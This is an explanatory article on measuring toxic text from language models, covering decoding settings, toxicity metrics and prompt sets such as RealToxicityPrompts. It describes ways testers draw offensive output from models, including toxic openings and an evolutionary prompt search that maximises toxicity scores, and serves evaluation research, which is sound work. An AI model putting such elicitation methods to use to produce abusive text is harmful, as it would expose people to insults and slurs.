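# Measuring Toxic Content in Language Models by Elicitation and Extraction

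## Background: how a language model comes to produce offensive text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. After training on very large amounts of writing, most of it from the web, it can continue a sentence, answer a question or draft a letter. It can also produce insults, slurs and other offensive language. Developers and outside researchers try to measure how much of this language a model produces, to compare models or check whether a change in training has reduced it. The result depends heavily on how they prompt the model, because of how models produce text.

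### From token probabilities to strings

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that many of the early toxicity experiments used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole string is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

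p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability a model gives a string is the product of the probabilities it gives each token after the ones before it. In an invented example where each word is one token, a model gives "The" a probability of 0.04 as the first word, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "swore" 0.05 after "The cat". The probability of "The cat swore" is then 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. Long strings have very low probabilities even when each token is fairly likely, so a low probability doesn't show that a model would never write the string.

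A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the tokenizer's builders split a large body of text into bytes (roughly, single characters), find the most frequent pair of neighbours, merge it into a new token, and repeat. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given string always produces the same token sequence, called its canonical tokenization. Other token sequences can spell the same string. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis point out in *Validating Large Language Models with RELM* (2022) that GPT-2's tokens can spell "The" in four ways. The usual calculation of a string's probability, however, counts only the canonical one.

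### Decoding

A decoding method turns a language model's probabilities into text by picking one token, appending it to the input, and repeating the process with the model's new probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Top-k decoding keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and samples from them. Nucleus decoding, also known as top-p, instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread across many of them and fewer when one token dominates.

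Temperature works differently. A model first computes a raw score xᵢ for each token, and the decoder divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) gives the standard formula:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution in favour of the likeliest tokens, and one above 1 flattens it. Suppose that only four tokens can follow "The cat":

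| Next token | Model's own probability | Greedy | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 50% | 100% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 68.5% | 37.9% |
| slept | 30% | 0 | 37.5% | 31.6% | 24.7% | 29.4% |
| ran | 15% | 0 | 0 | 15.8% | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| swore | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 12.0% |

Greedy, top-k and nucleus decoding all make "The cat swore" impossible here, along with every longer text that begins that way. Changing the temperature leaves it possible, with the probability of the last word ranging from 0.7% to 12%. The model is the same in every column. Cut-offs used in practice are looser than k = 2 (Kuchnik and colleagues kept the top 40 tokens in their toxicity tests), but even a top-40 cut-off gives an offensive word ranked 41st zero probability.

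The effect of sampling settings on real models is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *SafeChain* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The safety score of one small model from DeepSeek's R1 series fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while the choice of k or p made no significant difference. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7 on six models and found no significant effect. The two results may well be compatible, because a temperature of 0.7 still favours the most likely tokens. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a refusal, mild random sampling will rarely produce anything else.

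### Where the offensive text comes from

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in existing text, which raises the probability of whatever came next in that text. Some of that text is offensive, so the model learns insults even though developers don't set out to teach them. A model with only this training is called a base model.

Much of the training text comes from web archives. According to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), one archive, Common Crawl, supplied more than 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity scorer over two collections of about eight million web documents each. It marked 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's own training set as toxic, or about 340,000, and 2.1% of those in an open imitation of that set. OpenAI had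 already tried to filter offensive sources out of GPT-2's training set.

Later counts of toxic web pages differ in what they measure. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label three million pages and found toxic content on 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl, 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are filtered collections that developers use for training. The paper's definition of toxic content covers five kinds of harm, including pornography, misinformation and instructions for crime. Hate and violence account for only 0.2 to 0.3% of pages. An older estimate, which *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* repeats, put hate speech alone on 2 to 6% of Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues object that the older work relied on keywords, which also catch news reports and educational pages. The tenfold gap for the same archive probably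 comes more from differences in definitions and tools than from the web itself.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that offensive training data makes a model's output more offensive, which a correlation alone could not establish. The researchers trained a series of models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They kept the amount of filtered web text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, so that it made up between 0 and 25% of the data. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model's output scored 31 without 4chan posts and 46 when they made up 10% of the data. The score without 4chan posts was well above zero partly because the test prompts came from a set that Gehman and colleagues had built to draw out toxic text.

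### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model continues the text it is given. In web writing, abusive words are more likely to follow an abusive opening, and a base model reproduces that pattern. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models more than 10,000 openings from web pages and had each model generate up to 200 tokens. The result was labelled toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic, against about 10% when it was safe. The 76% probably somewhat overstates the models' own contribution, because the labeller judged the opening and continuation together, and a toxic opening can lead to a toxic label even when the continuation adds little.

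An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to answer requests. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer. When a request asks for abusive text, people usually prefer a polite refusal, so the training makes offensive continuations less likely and refusals more likely.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared both versions of two small open models, using the same toxic and non-toxic openings for each:

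| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.26% | 4.67% |

Zhang and colleagues call these percentages toxicity probabilities but describe them as averaged scores, so the contrast between rows is more reliable than any single figure. Instruction tuning nearly removed toxic output after harmless openings but left most of it after toxic ones.

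A base model's score is also a poor guide to how the tuned version will behave. Li and colleagues gave their models preference training, which pushes a model towards the better of two answers. The score of the model trained on clean data fell only from 31 to 30, while the score of the model trained on data with 10% 4chan posts fell from 46 to 13. The researchers' explanation is that a model with more exposure to toxic text forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more cleanly. However, they cite earlier work in which the capacity for toxic output survived such training and was easy to bring back.

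### What counts as toxic

Toxicity means rude, hateful or otherwise offensive language, as defined by whichever scorer or annotation guide is in use. The most common wording comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the page for Perspective API, a widely used automatic scorer. It defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition depends on how readers react, which varies from person to person.

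Explicit toxicity is offensive text that anyone can recognise by its words, such as profanity and slurs, and a simple word list will catch much of it. Implicit toxicity works through sarcasm, euphemism or stereotype. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) drew this distinction early and noted that both people and software find the implicit kind harder to detect. *MDIT-Bench* (2025) adds that such text can even be positive in tone. A test restricted to explicit toxicity can therefore be labelled reliably, but it leaves out implicit toxicity.

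People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic when it is neither clearly offensive nor clearly harmless. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate social media comments, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. That figure overstates everyday disagreement because the researchers deliberately picked more comments from the middle of the toxicity scale. In their pilot, agreement was 90% for comments with the lowest automatic toxicity scores and about 65% for some of those in the middle. Other things equal, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, and 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being targeted, perhaps because they had grown used to it.

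*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines a dataset in which raters labelled posts and highlighted the words that decided their label. Raters split on 48.7% of the posts. Where one rater chose "hateful" and another "offensive", 73% of the pairs had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These raters had apparently responded to the same words but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. With only three raters per post, some of the disagreement could still be noise, but inattention does not explain the overlap well.

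Whether raters find a post toxic also depends on whether they belong to the group it discusses. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) collected ratings of posts about eight social groups from members of each group and from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, although they underrated the harm in posts about Asian people. Reclaimed language, where members of a group use an old slur among themselves, is a typical borderline case because whether the word offends depends on who is speaking to whom. A sentence from a language model has no such speaker, so the rater has to imagine one.

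### Elicitation and extraction

Testers examine a model's offensive text in two ways. In elicitation, they give the model prompts, let it write freely, and observe how offensive the results are. For example, they might give it the opening "The traffic this morning was", collect 100 continuations, and count the ones that contain swearing.

In extraction, testers choose the text in advance and check whether the model can produce it under a stated decoding rule. For example, they might check whether "damn awful" can follow the same opening under top-k decoding with k = 40. It can if each token is among the 40 most probable at its step. The test can also cover every string that matches a pattern. Kuchnik and colleagues count a string as extractable if its probability under the decoding rule is above zero. They note that the test is meaningless without a cut-off such as top-k, because a model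 gives nearly every string some probability.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose "damn" ranks 30th after the opening and has a probability of one in a thousand. Extraction finds it, but a tester who draws 100 continuations will miss it about nine times in ten (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If "damn" ranks 41st instead, extraction fails, even though the continuations may be full of other swear words that nobody looked for.

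Even within elicitation, the choice of prompt can greatly change the measured toxicity. Using the same scorer throughout, Gehman and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of 25 texts from GPT-2 would be toxic. It was 0.33 when the model was given only a start symbol, 0.48 after non-toxic openings and 0.88 after toxic ones. Measured toxicity also depends on the number of texts sampled. For unprompted texts, the expected highest toxicity score rose from 0.44 with 25 texts to 0.65 with 100.

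The spread can be wider still for instruction-tuned models. *TriEval* (2026) put direct requests for abusive text to four of them, from Meta, Mistral AI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and every model refused every request. Meta's Llama 3 8B declined to write a hurtful message and suggested an honest conversation instead. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, scored 63% when Zhang and colleagues gave it toxic openings to continue. A tester who used only one of these sets of prompts would have called such a model safe or unsafe depending on the set.

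## Deciding what the number should mean

Two testers can give a model the same prompts, collect the same outputs and still publish very different toxicity figures, because they can summarize the scores in different ways. Researchers use at least six summary quantities and often call all of them "toxicity". The right choice depends on what someone plans to do with the result.

### Quantities for freely generated text

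Suppose a tester gives a model two prompts and collects three outputs for each. An automatic scorer rates every output from 0 to 1, and the tester counts an output as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The toxic fraction is the share of all outputs that are toxic. Here it is one in six, or 17%. For N prompts with k outputs each, where sᵢⱼ is the score of output j for prompt i:

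toxic fraction = (number of outputs with sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5) / (N × k)

The toxic fraction, the share of outputs that are toxic, is the main toxicity measure in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, a public comparison of many models on the same tests. It suits a company that wants to know how much offensive text its product will generate. At a toxic fraction of 1%, a writing assistant that offers a million suggestions a day produces about 10,000 toxic ones. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a family of Google language models, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. The estimate applies to a product only if the test prompts resemble what its users type.

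The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k outputs is toxic. Prompt A has a toxic output and prompt B has none, so the toxicity probability is 50%.

toxicity probability = (number of prompts with maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5) / N

(Here k is the number of outputs per prompt, not the cut-off in top-k decoding.) This measure suits a product that shows several suggestions at once, or has a "try again" button, where a single offensive result counts as a failure.

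The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. In the example it is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55.

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

A developer might use expected maximum toxicity to check whether a change in training has made a model's worst outputs milder. Because it averages the scores themselves, outputs below the toxic threshold also affect it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored HELM's stored outputs with a newer version of Perspective API. After non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and an open model called T0pp both had a toxic fraction of 1.0%, and their toxicity probabilities were 4.4% and 4.6%. Their expected maximum toxicities were further apart, at 0.159 and 0.205. Too few prompts led to toxic text to explain that gap,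 so much of it must come from outputs below the threshold.

### Quantities for particular strings and for searches

Extraction gives a yes or no for each string. In symbols, the criterion that Kuchnik and colleagues use for a string x after an opening c is:

x is extractable after c if p(x | c) > 0 under the decoding rule

Calculating whether a model can produce a given string is most useful when it can't. If top-40 decoding gives a slur zero probability after a certain opening, sampling will never produce it there. Without that calculation, even a million clean samples can't rule out a toxic one in the next million. The guarantee covers only that string, that opening and that decoding rule.

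A tester with a list of offensive strings, or a pattern that describes them, can count how many distinct ones are extractable. The count helps with comparisons, such as whether a new filter blocks more of the list than the old one. But it depends on how the tester defines "distinct". Listing every insult in both lower and upper case can double the count without covering any new insults.

Finally, some testers search for prompts that draw out the most offensive text they can find, and report the highest score:

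worst output found = highest score among all outputs the search has collected

*ToxSearch* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that alters and combines prompts, using Perspective API's 0-to-1 scale to measure whether each new prompt elicits more toxic text than the prompts it came from. Even one sufficiently toxic output can justify delaying a release, because it proves that a failure exists and gives developers a case to fix. Its score doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see such text, and it is only a lower limit on how toxic the model's output can get, since a longer search may find something worse.

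### How the number of outputs changes the result

A toxicity probability means little without its k. Let p be the chance that a single output is toxic. The chance that k independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is toxic is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 after non-toxic openings, meaning the chance that at least one of 25 outputs was toxic. If every opening carried the same risk p per output, 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48, which gives p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25), or about 2.6%. Such a model might therefore write something toxic only once in 39 attempts. With five outputs per opening instead of 25, its toxicity probability would be about 12%.

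Real prompts are not all alike, though, and this makes the conversion much less certain. Here are three invented sets of prompts that all produce a toxicity probability of 48% at k = 25:

| Set of prompts | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a toxic rate of 2.6% | 2.6% | 12% | 48% | 93% |
| 52% of prompts have a rate of 10%, the rest never lead to toxic text | 5.2% | 21% | 48% | 52% |
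| 48% of prompts always lead to toxic text, the rest never do | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% |

The k = 1 column is also the average toxic rate per output. It ranges from 2.6% to 48%, and 2.6% is the lowest value possible. Once a prompt's rate is fairly high, 25 outputs will almost certainly include a toxic one, so raising the rate further barely changes the toxicity probability. The curve 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ is therefore concave, meaning it flattens as p rises. For a concave curve, the average of the values at several points is never higher than the value at the average of those points (Jensen's inequality). Since the average toxicity probability is 0.48, the curve's value at the average rate must be at least 0.48, which puts the average rate at 2.6% or more.

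The k = 5 figure can lie anywhere from 12% to 48%. The upper limit holds because the first five outputs are part of the 25, so they can't contain toxic text for more prompts than the full 25 do. A similar argument gives the lower limit.

Gehman and colleagues say a higher toxicity probability means that the model generates toxic text more often. That is true for a single prompt, but it can fail for a set of prompts. The model in the table's first row writes toxic text far less often than the one in the last row, but its toxicity probability at k = 100 is nearly twice as high.

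There is good evidence that prompts differ in how likely they are to produce toxic output. *GLaM* reports that when a model with 8 billion parameters continued a few unusual non-toxic openings, even the least toxic of the 25 continuations for each opening had a toxicity score of 0.8. If every output had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, 25 toxic ones in a row would essentially never happen.

HELM calculates both quantities from the same outputs, and its results show the same pattern. In the table that Pozzobon and colleagues compiled, GPT-3 has a toxicity probability of 0.117 after non-toxic prompts, with five outputs per prompt. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, that would imply a toxic fraction of 2.5%, but HELM counted 3.4%. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the implied fraction is 1.5% and the counted fraction is 1.9%. HELM counts repeated copies of the same toxic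 text only once, which should, if anything, narrow these gaps.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) made a more direct check in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They took one output per prompt from the small version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues had tested, using the same decoding settings, and found that 4.2% of outputs were toxic. That is above the 2.6% minimum, as expected, but the comparison is loose. Surana and colleagues describe their prompts as non-toxic in some places and mostly non-toxic in others, and toxic prompts would raise the figure. They also scored their outputs years after Gehman and colleagues did, and newer versions of Perspective API have tended to give lower scores.

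A tester who has kept the individual scores doesn't need to guess at smaller values of k. If t of a prompt's 25 outputs were toxic, the chance that five of them picked at random include at least one toxic output is:

1 − C(25 − t, 5) / C(25, 5)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One toxic output among the 25 gives 20%, and five give 71%. Averaging over all prompts estimates the toxicity probability at k = 5. Twenty-five outputs per prompt are too few to estimate it for much larger k. If all 25 are clean, a tester can't distinguish a prompt that never leads to toxic text from one that does so once in 1,000 attempts, and the toxicity probabilities of those two prompts differ greatly at k = 1,000.

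Expected maximum toxicity has no such simple formula, because it depends on the whole distribution of scores. To show how it grows with the number of unprompted outputs, Gehman and colleagues generated a pool of 10,000 outputs per model. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random samples from the pool and averaged the highest score from each.

### Why extractable does not mean likely

Extractability has the opposite weakness to sampling, since it can flag text that nobody will ever see. Suppose an offensive sentence is 20 tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.01 given the tokens before it. A token with a 1% chance can easily be among the 40 most probable, so the whole sentence can pass a top-40 extraction test even though its probability is only 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

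The rescaling in top-40 decoding raises the sentence's probability a little. If the top 40 tokens hold 80% of the probability at each step, each token's 1% becomes 1.25%, and the probability of the whole sentence rises to about 10⁻³⁸. A tester who drew a billion outputs a second for the age of the universe would still have almost no chance of seeing it.

Researchers who study memorisation, meaning how much of its training text a model can reproduce, have worked on a closely related problem. Many of their tests used greedy decoding, which gives every string a probability of either 0 or 1. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that such a test yields only one bit per string. It can also miss strings that are quite likely under ordinary sampling. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*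 (2024), greedy decoding failed to reproduce a passage because one of its tokens was only the second most likely at that step, but under top-40 sampling the model produced the exact passage 16.2% of the time.

The 2024 paper's remedy is to ask how many attempts a user would need. If a string has probability q in one attempt, the number of attempts n that gives at least a probability P of seeing it once is, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) writes it in slightly different notation:

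n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

For the 16.2% passage, four attempts give a slightly better than even chance of producing it at least once, and 17 give a 95% chance. For the 20-token sentence with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, an even chance takes about 7 × 10³⁹ attempts. Testers can calculate these probabilities without making the attempts, by multiplying the model's token probabilities. According to the 2025 study of books, this takes less computation than generating text and checking it for a match.

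A tester who still wants a yes-or-no answer can set a minimum probability, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) does for memorised text. For offensive strings, the minimum could depend on how much people use the product. A minimum of one in a million would be strict for a small internal tool but lax for a chatbot that writes a billion replies a day.

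Counts of extractable strings have the same problem. A model with 1,000 extractable slurs, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, looks much worse than a model with one whose probability is 5%, although only the second would ever output a slur in practice. Adding up the probabilities solves this. The sum is the chance that the model's output begins with one of the listed strings, provided that no listed string is the beginning of another.

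### Four protocols for one set of prompts

Researchers have run many models on RealToxicityPrompts, the set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues built from web text. The shared name makes the results look comparable, but the procedures differ considerably:

| Test | Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Decoding | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 25, up to 20 tokens each | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability |
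| GLaM | 10,000 | 25, up to 100 tokens each | Top-40 | Average score, by toxicity of the prompt |
| LLaMA | 100,000 | 1 | Greedy | Average score |
| HELM | 1,000 | 5 | Depends on the model's provider | Toxic fraction |

The GLaM and LLaMA rows report another quantity, the average score, which is 0.27 in the two-prompt example above. Meta's largest original LLaMA model averaged 0.128, which does not mean that 12.8% of its outputs were toxic. The same average could come from every output scoring 0.128, in which case none would be toxic, or from about a quarter scoring exactly 0.5 and the rest zero. The gap between 0.128 and GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts also does not show that LLaMA is four times cleaner, because the LLaMA figure averages single outputs and the GPT-2 figure averages the worst of 25.

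Greedy decoding can also give a different result from sampling. If a model's most probable continuation is harmless, a greedy test records a harmless result, even if one in ten sampled continuations would be toxic. The test can also overstate toxicity, when the most probable continuation is toxic but most of the alternatives are not.

Longer outputs give a model more opportunities to write something offensive. If each stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 2.6% chance of containing toxic text, 100 tokens would have a 12% chance, by the same formula as for repeated outputs. The scorer may also rate longer text as more toxic. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a Chinese-English model, used outputs of up to 128 tokens but scored only the first complete sentence of each, because Perspective API's scores seemed to rise with sentence length. The GLaM test gave empty outputs a score of zero, so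 a model that often stops immediately would look less toxic.

When Pozzobon and colleagues tried to reproduce HELM's results, they found several less visible differences from the original test. HELM's default settings include both top-p = 1, which removes no tokens, and top-k = 1, which is greedy decoding. Where a provider's software gives priority to top-k, the five outputs are probably identical. HELM counts five identical toxic outputs as one toxic text out of five, for a toxic fraction of 20% instead of 100%. HELM also uses Perspective API's score for the first section of text that the scorer identifies, while Gehman and colleagues used the score for the whole output.

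GPT-3's scores show how much this can matter. Its toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts was 0.50 in the original test and 0.117 in HELM. Most of the drop probably comes from the change in k from 25 to 5. That change alone would lower the probability to 0.13 if all prompts were alike, and by less than that because prompts differ. HELM's figure is slightly below 0.13, so its other choices probably lowered the result as well, although some of the difference could be chance because HELM used fewer prompts.

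### Identifying the quantity in recent results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report several of these quantities, and readers often have to work out which one a table contains. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, gives models toxic openings and reports the share of continuations that are safe. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the toxic fraction for toxic prompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports toxicity scores, so its figures belong with the average scores, but it uses a different scorer, Detoxify, and continuations of only ten tokens.

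*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses the original two measures and reports an average maximum toxicity of 0.385 and a toxicity probability of 0.254 for GPT-2 Large. *DExperts* (2021), which introduced a method for making generated text less toxic, reported 0.527 and 0.520 for its GPT-2 baseline. The measures have the same names and definitions in both papers, but the toxicity probability in the later paper is about half as high. Changes in the scorer are a likely cause. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts text in 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

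The percentages that Zhang and colleagues describe as average scores can't be averages, because one of them is higher than the maximum the paper reports for the same model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has a figure of 98.75% after toxic openings, but its expected maximum toxicity, which the paper defines as the highest score a model could reach, is only 0.84. Both numbers make sense under the usual definitions, which would mean that nearly every opening led to toxic text and that the highest scores averaged 0.84. The percentages are therefore probably toxicity probabilities if the researchers drew several outputs per opening, or toxic fractions if they drew only one.

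## Choosing the prompts

A tester can prompt a language model with a start symbol alone, harmless text, offensive text, a direct request for abuse, an instruction to play a character, or text in another language. Each choice measures something different about the model, and the results can differ widely. Three papers from 2026 cover the same model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues gave it sentence openings. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave it a system instruction (a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation) and then asked it to continue toxic openings. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech about minority groups that mostly avoids slurs.

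| What the model received | Toxic output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic openings | 2.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Toxic openings | 62.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Toxic openings inside a request, neutral system instruction | 3.2% | Kini and colleagues |
| The same, with a system instruction that forbids toxic text | 1.0% | Kini and colleagues |
| ToxiGen prompts | 39.5% | *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* |

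The gap between 62.8% and 3.2% is the most surprising. Both teams took their toxic openings from DecodingTrust, a 2023 collection of tests for chat models, and scored the outputs with Perspective API. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting. Kini and colleagues report the share of responses that were toxic, while the figures from Zhang and colleagues may be toxicity probabilities. With 25 outputs per opening, a rate of 3.2% per output could mean as much as a 56% chance of at least one toxic output. The words around the opening probably matter too, because a model can decline a request but may just finish a bare half-sentence.

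### No prompt

Gehman and colleagues drew their pools of 10,000 unprompted texts from five models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, which writes in a style set by a label at the start (here, web text or Wikipedia). For every model, the highest toxicity score in a sample of 100 texts averaged more than 0.5. In samples of 1,000, it averaged more than 0.9 for most of the models.

This text mostly reflects the training data, since none of it responds to anything the tester wrote. CTRL's Wikipedia setting produced clearly milder text than the other four. GPT-1, trained on a fairly toxic collection of books, needed the fewest attempts to produce something offensive.

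An unprompted test can't show how a model responds to what people type, and that response can eliminate the differences between models. When the researchers supplied non-toxic openings, the toxicity probability of CTRL's Wikipedia setting was 0.44, close to the 0.50 of its web setting. The test also resembles very few products, since a chatbot, for example, always responds to a user's message.

### RealToxicityPrompts

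Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts to test models that are given text to continue. They had autocomplete in mind, where software finishes a sentence that a person has begun. Most later work on elicitation uses RealToxicityPrompts or copies its method.

RealToxicityPrompts takes its prompts from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers used Perspective API to score sentences for toxicity from 0 to 1, then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range. They split each sentence in half, using the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt and keeping the second as a record of what the human writer had put next. They also scored the two halves separately. The finished set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

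Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt:

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| CTRL, web | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
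| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

For comparison, GPT-2's unprompted toxicity probability was 0.33. The kind of prompt made far more difference than the model did. GPT-3 scored almost the same as the version of GPT-2 in the table, despite having about 1,500 times as many parameters.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked innocent but ended at an awkward point, such as just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase that begins "full of". At least a tenth of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or from communities that Reddit had banned or restricted.

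The choice of prompt also affects how well a remedy seems to work. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, its toxicity probability fell by 73% without a prompt (from 0.33 to 0.09), but by only 33% after toxic prompts (from 0.88 to 0.59). Some of that difference arises because toxicity probabilities level off near 1. Converting them to rates per output, assuming that all prompts carry the same risk, gives drops of 76% and 57%. Even so, a developer who had tested only unprompted text would have overestimated how much the training reduced toxicity after toxic prompts.

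### Why the overall average describes no ordinary text

Equal bands make sense for studying how a model responds to more and less toxic prompts. Perspective API marked only 2.1% of the documents in the source collection as toxic, so a random sample of sentences would probably have contained few offensive ones. But equal bands also mean that half of the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts score 0.5 or more, which affects any average over the whole set.

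Let w be the share of toxic prompts. GPT-2's overall toxicity probability is then:

overall = w × 0.88 + (1 − w) × 0.48

In the published set, the share of toxic prompts, w, is 22%, which gives a score of 0.57. If w were 2%, the same model would score 0.49.

Reweighting in this way doesn't fully solve the problem, because the non-toxic prompts aren't ordinary either. About 50,000 of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only 21,744 prompts are, so at least 27,000 of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must be the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. A model trained on similar text will tend to complete these prompts with toxic text too, so GPT-2's 0.48 is probably too high for harmless writing in general.

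Selecting sentences by their total score also helps to explain why the toxicity of the first and second halves of the human-written sentences had a slightly negative correlation (−0.08). A toxic sentence with a clean first half nearly always needs an offensive second half. Gehman and colleagues conclude that the offensive part of a sentence usually falls in one half, but because of how they selected the sentences, the correlation can't show how people continue rude text in general.

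Many later researchers have gone further and tested only on prompts that they already knew to be difficult. *Projecting Out the Malice*, for example, uses 1,199 prompts from the hard part of RealToxicityPrompts. This saves computing time and produces plenty of toxic output for a remedy to reduce, but it doesn't measure typical output, and hard prompts for one model may be easy for another. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a test with 100 outputs per prompt, in which most prompts never led to toxic text. The worst prompt for a LLaMA model led to 27 toxic outputs from that model and three from OLMo, another open model. A fixed list of prompts that were hard for models in 2020 can easily miss the weak points of a newer one.

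### Instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues used DecodingTrust's toxic and non-toxic openings on seven open models: two base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which the background section described, and three others. Among those three, Google's Gemma 7B had 98.4% toxic output after toxic openings and 20.9% after non-toxic ones. The figures were 95.6% and 10.3% for Bloom 7B, and 87.0% and 5.9% for Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from Mistral AI.

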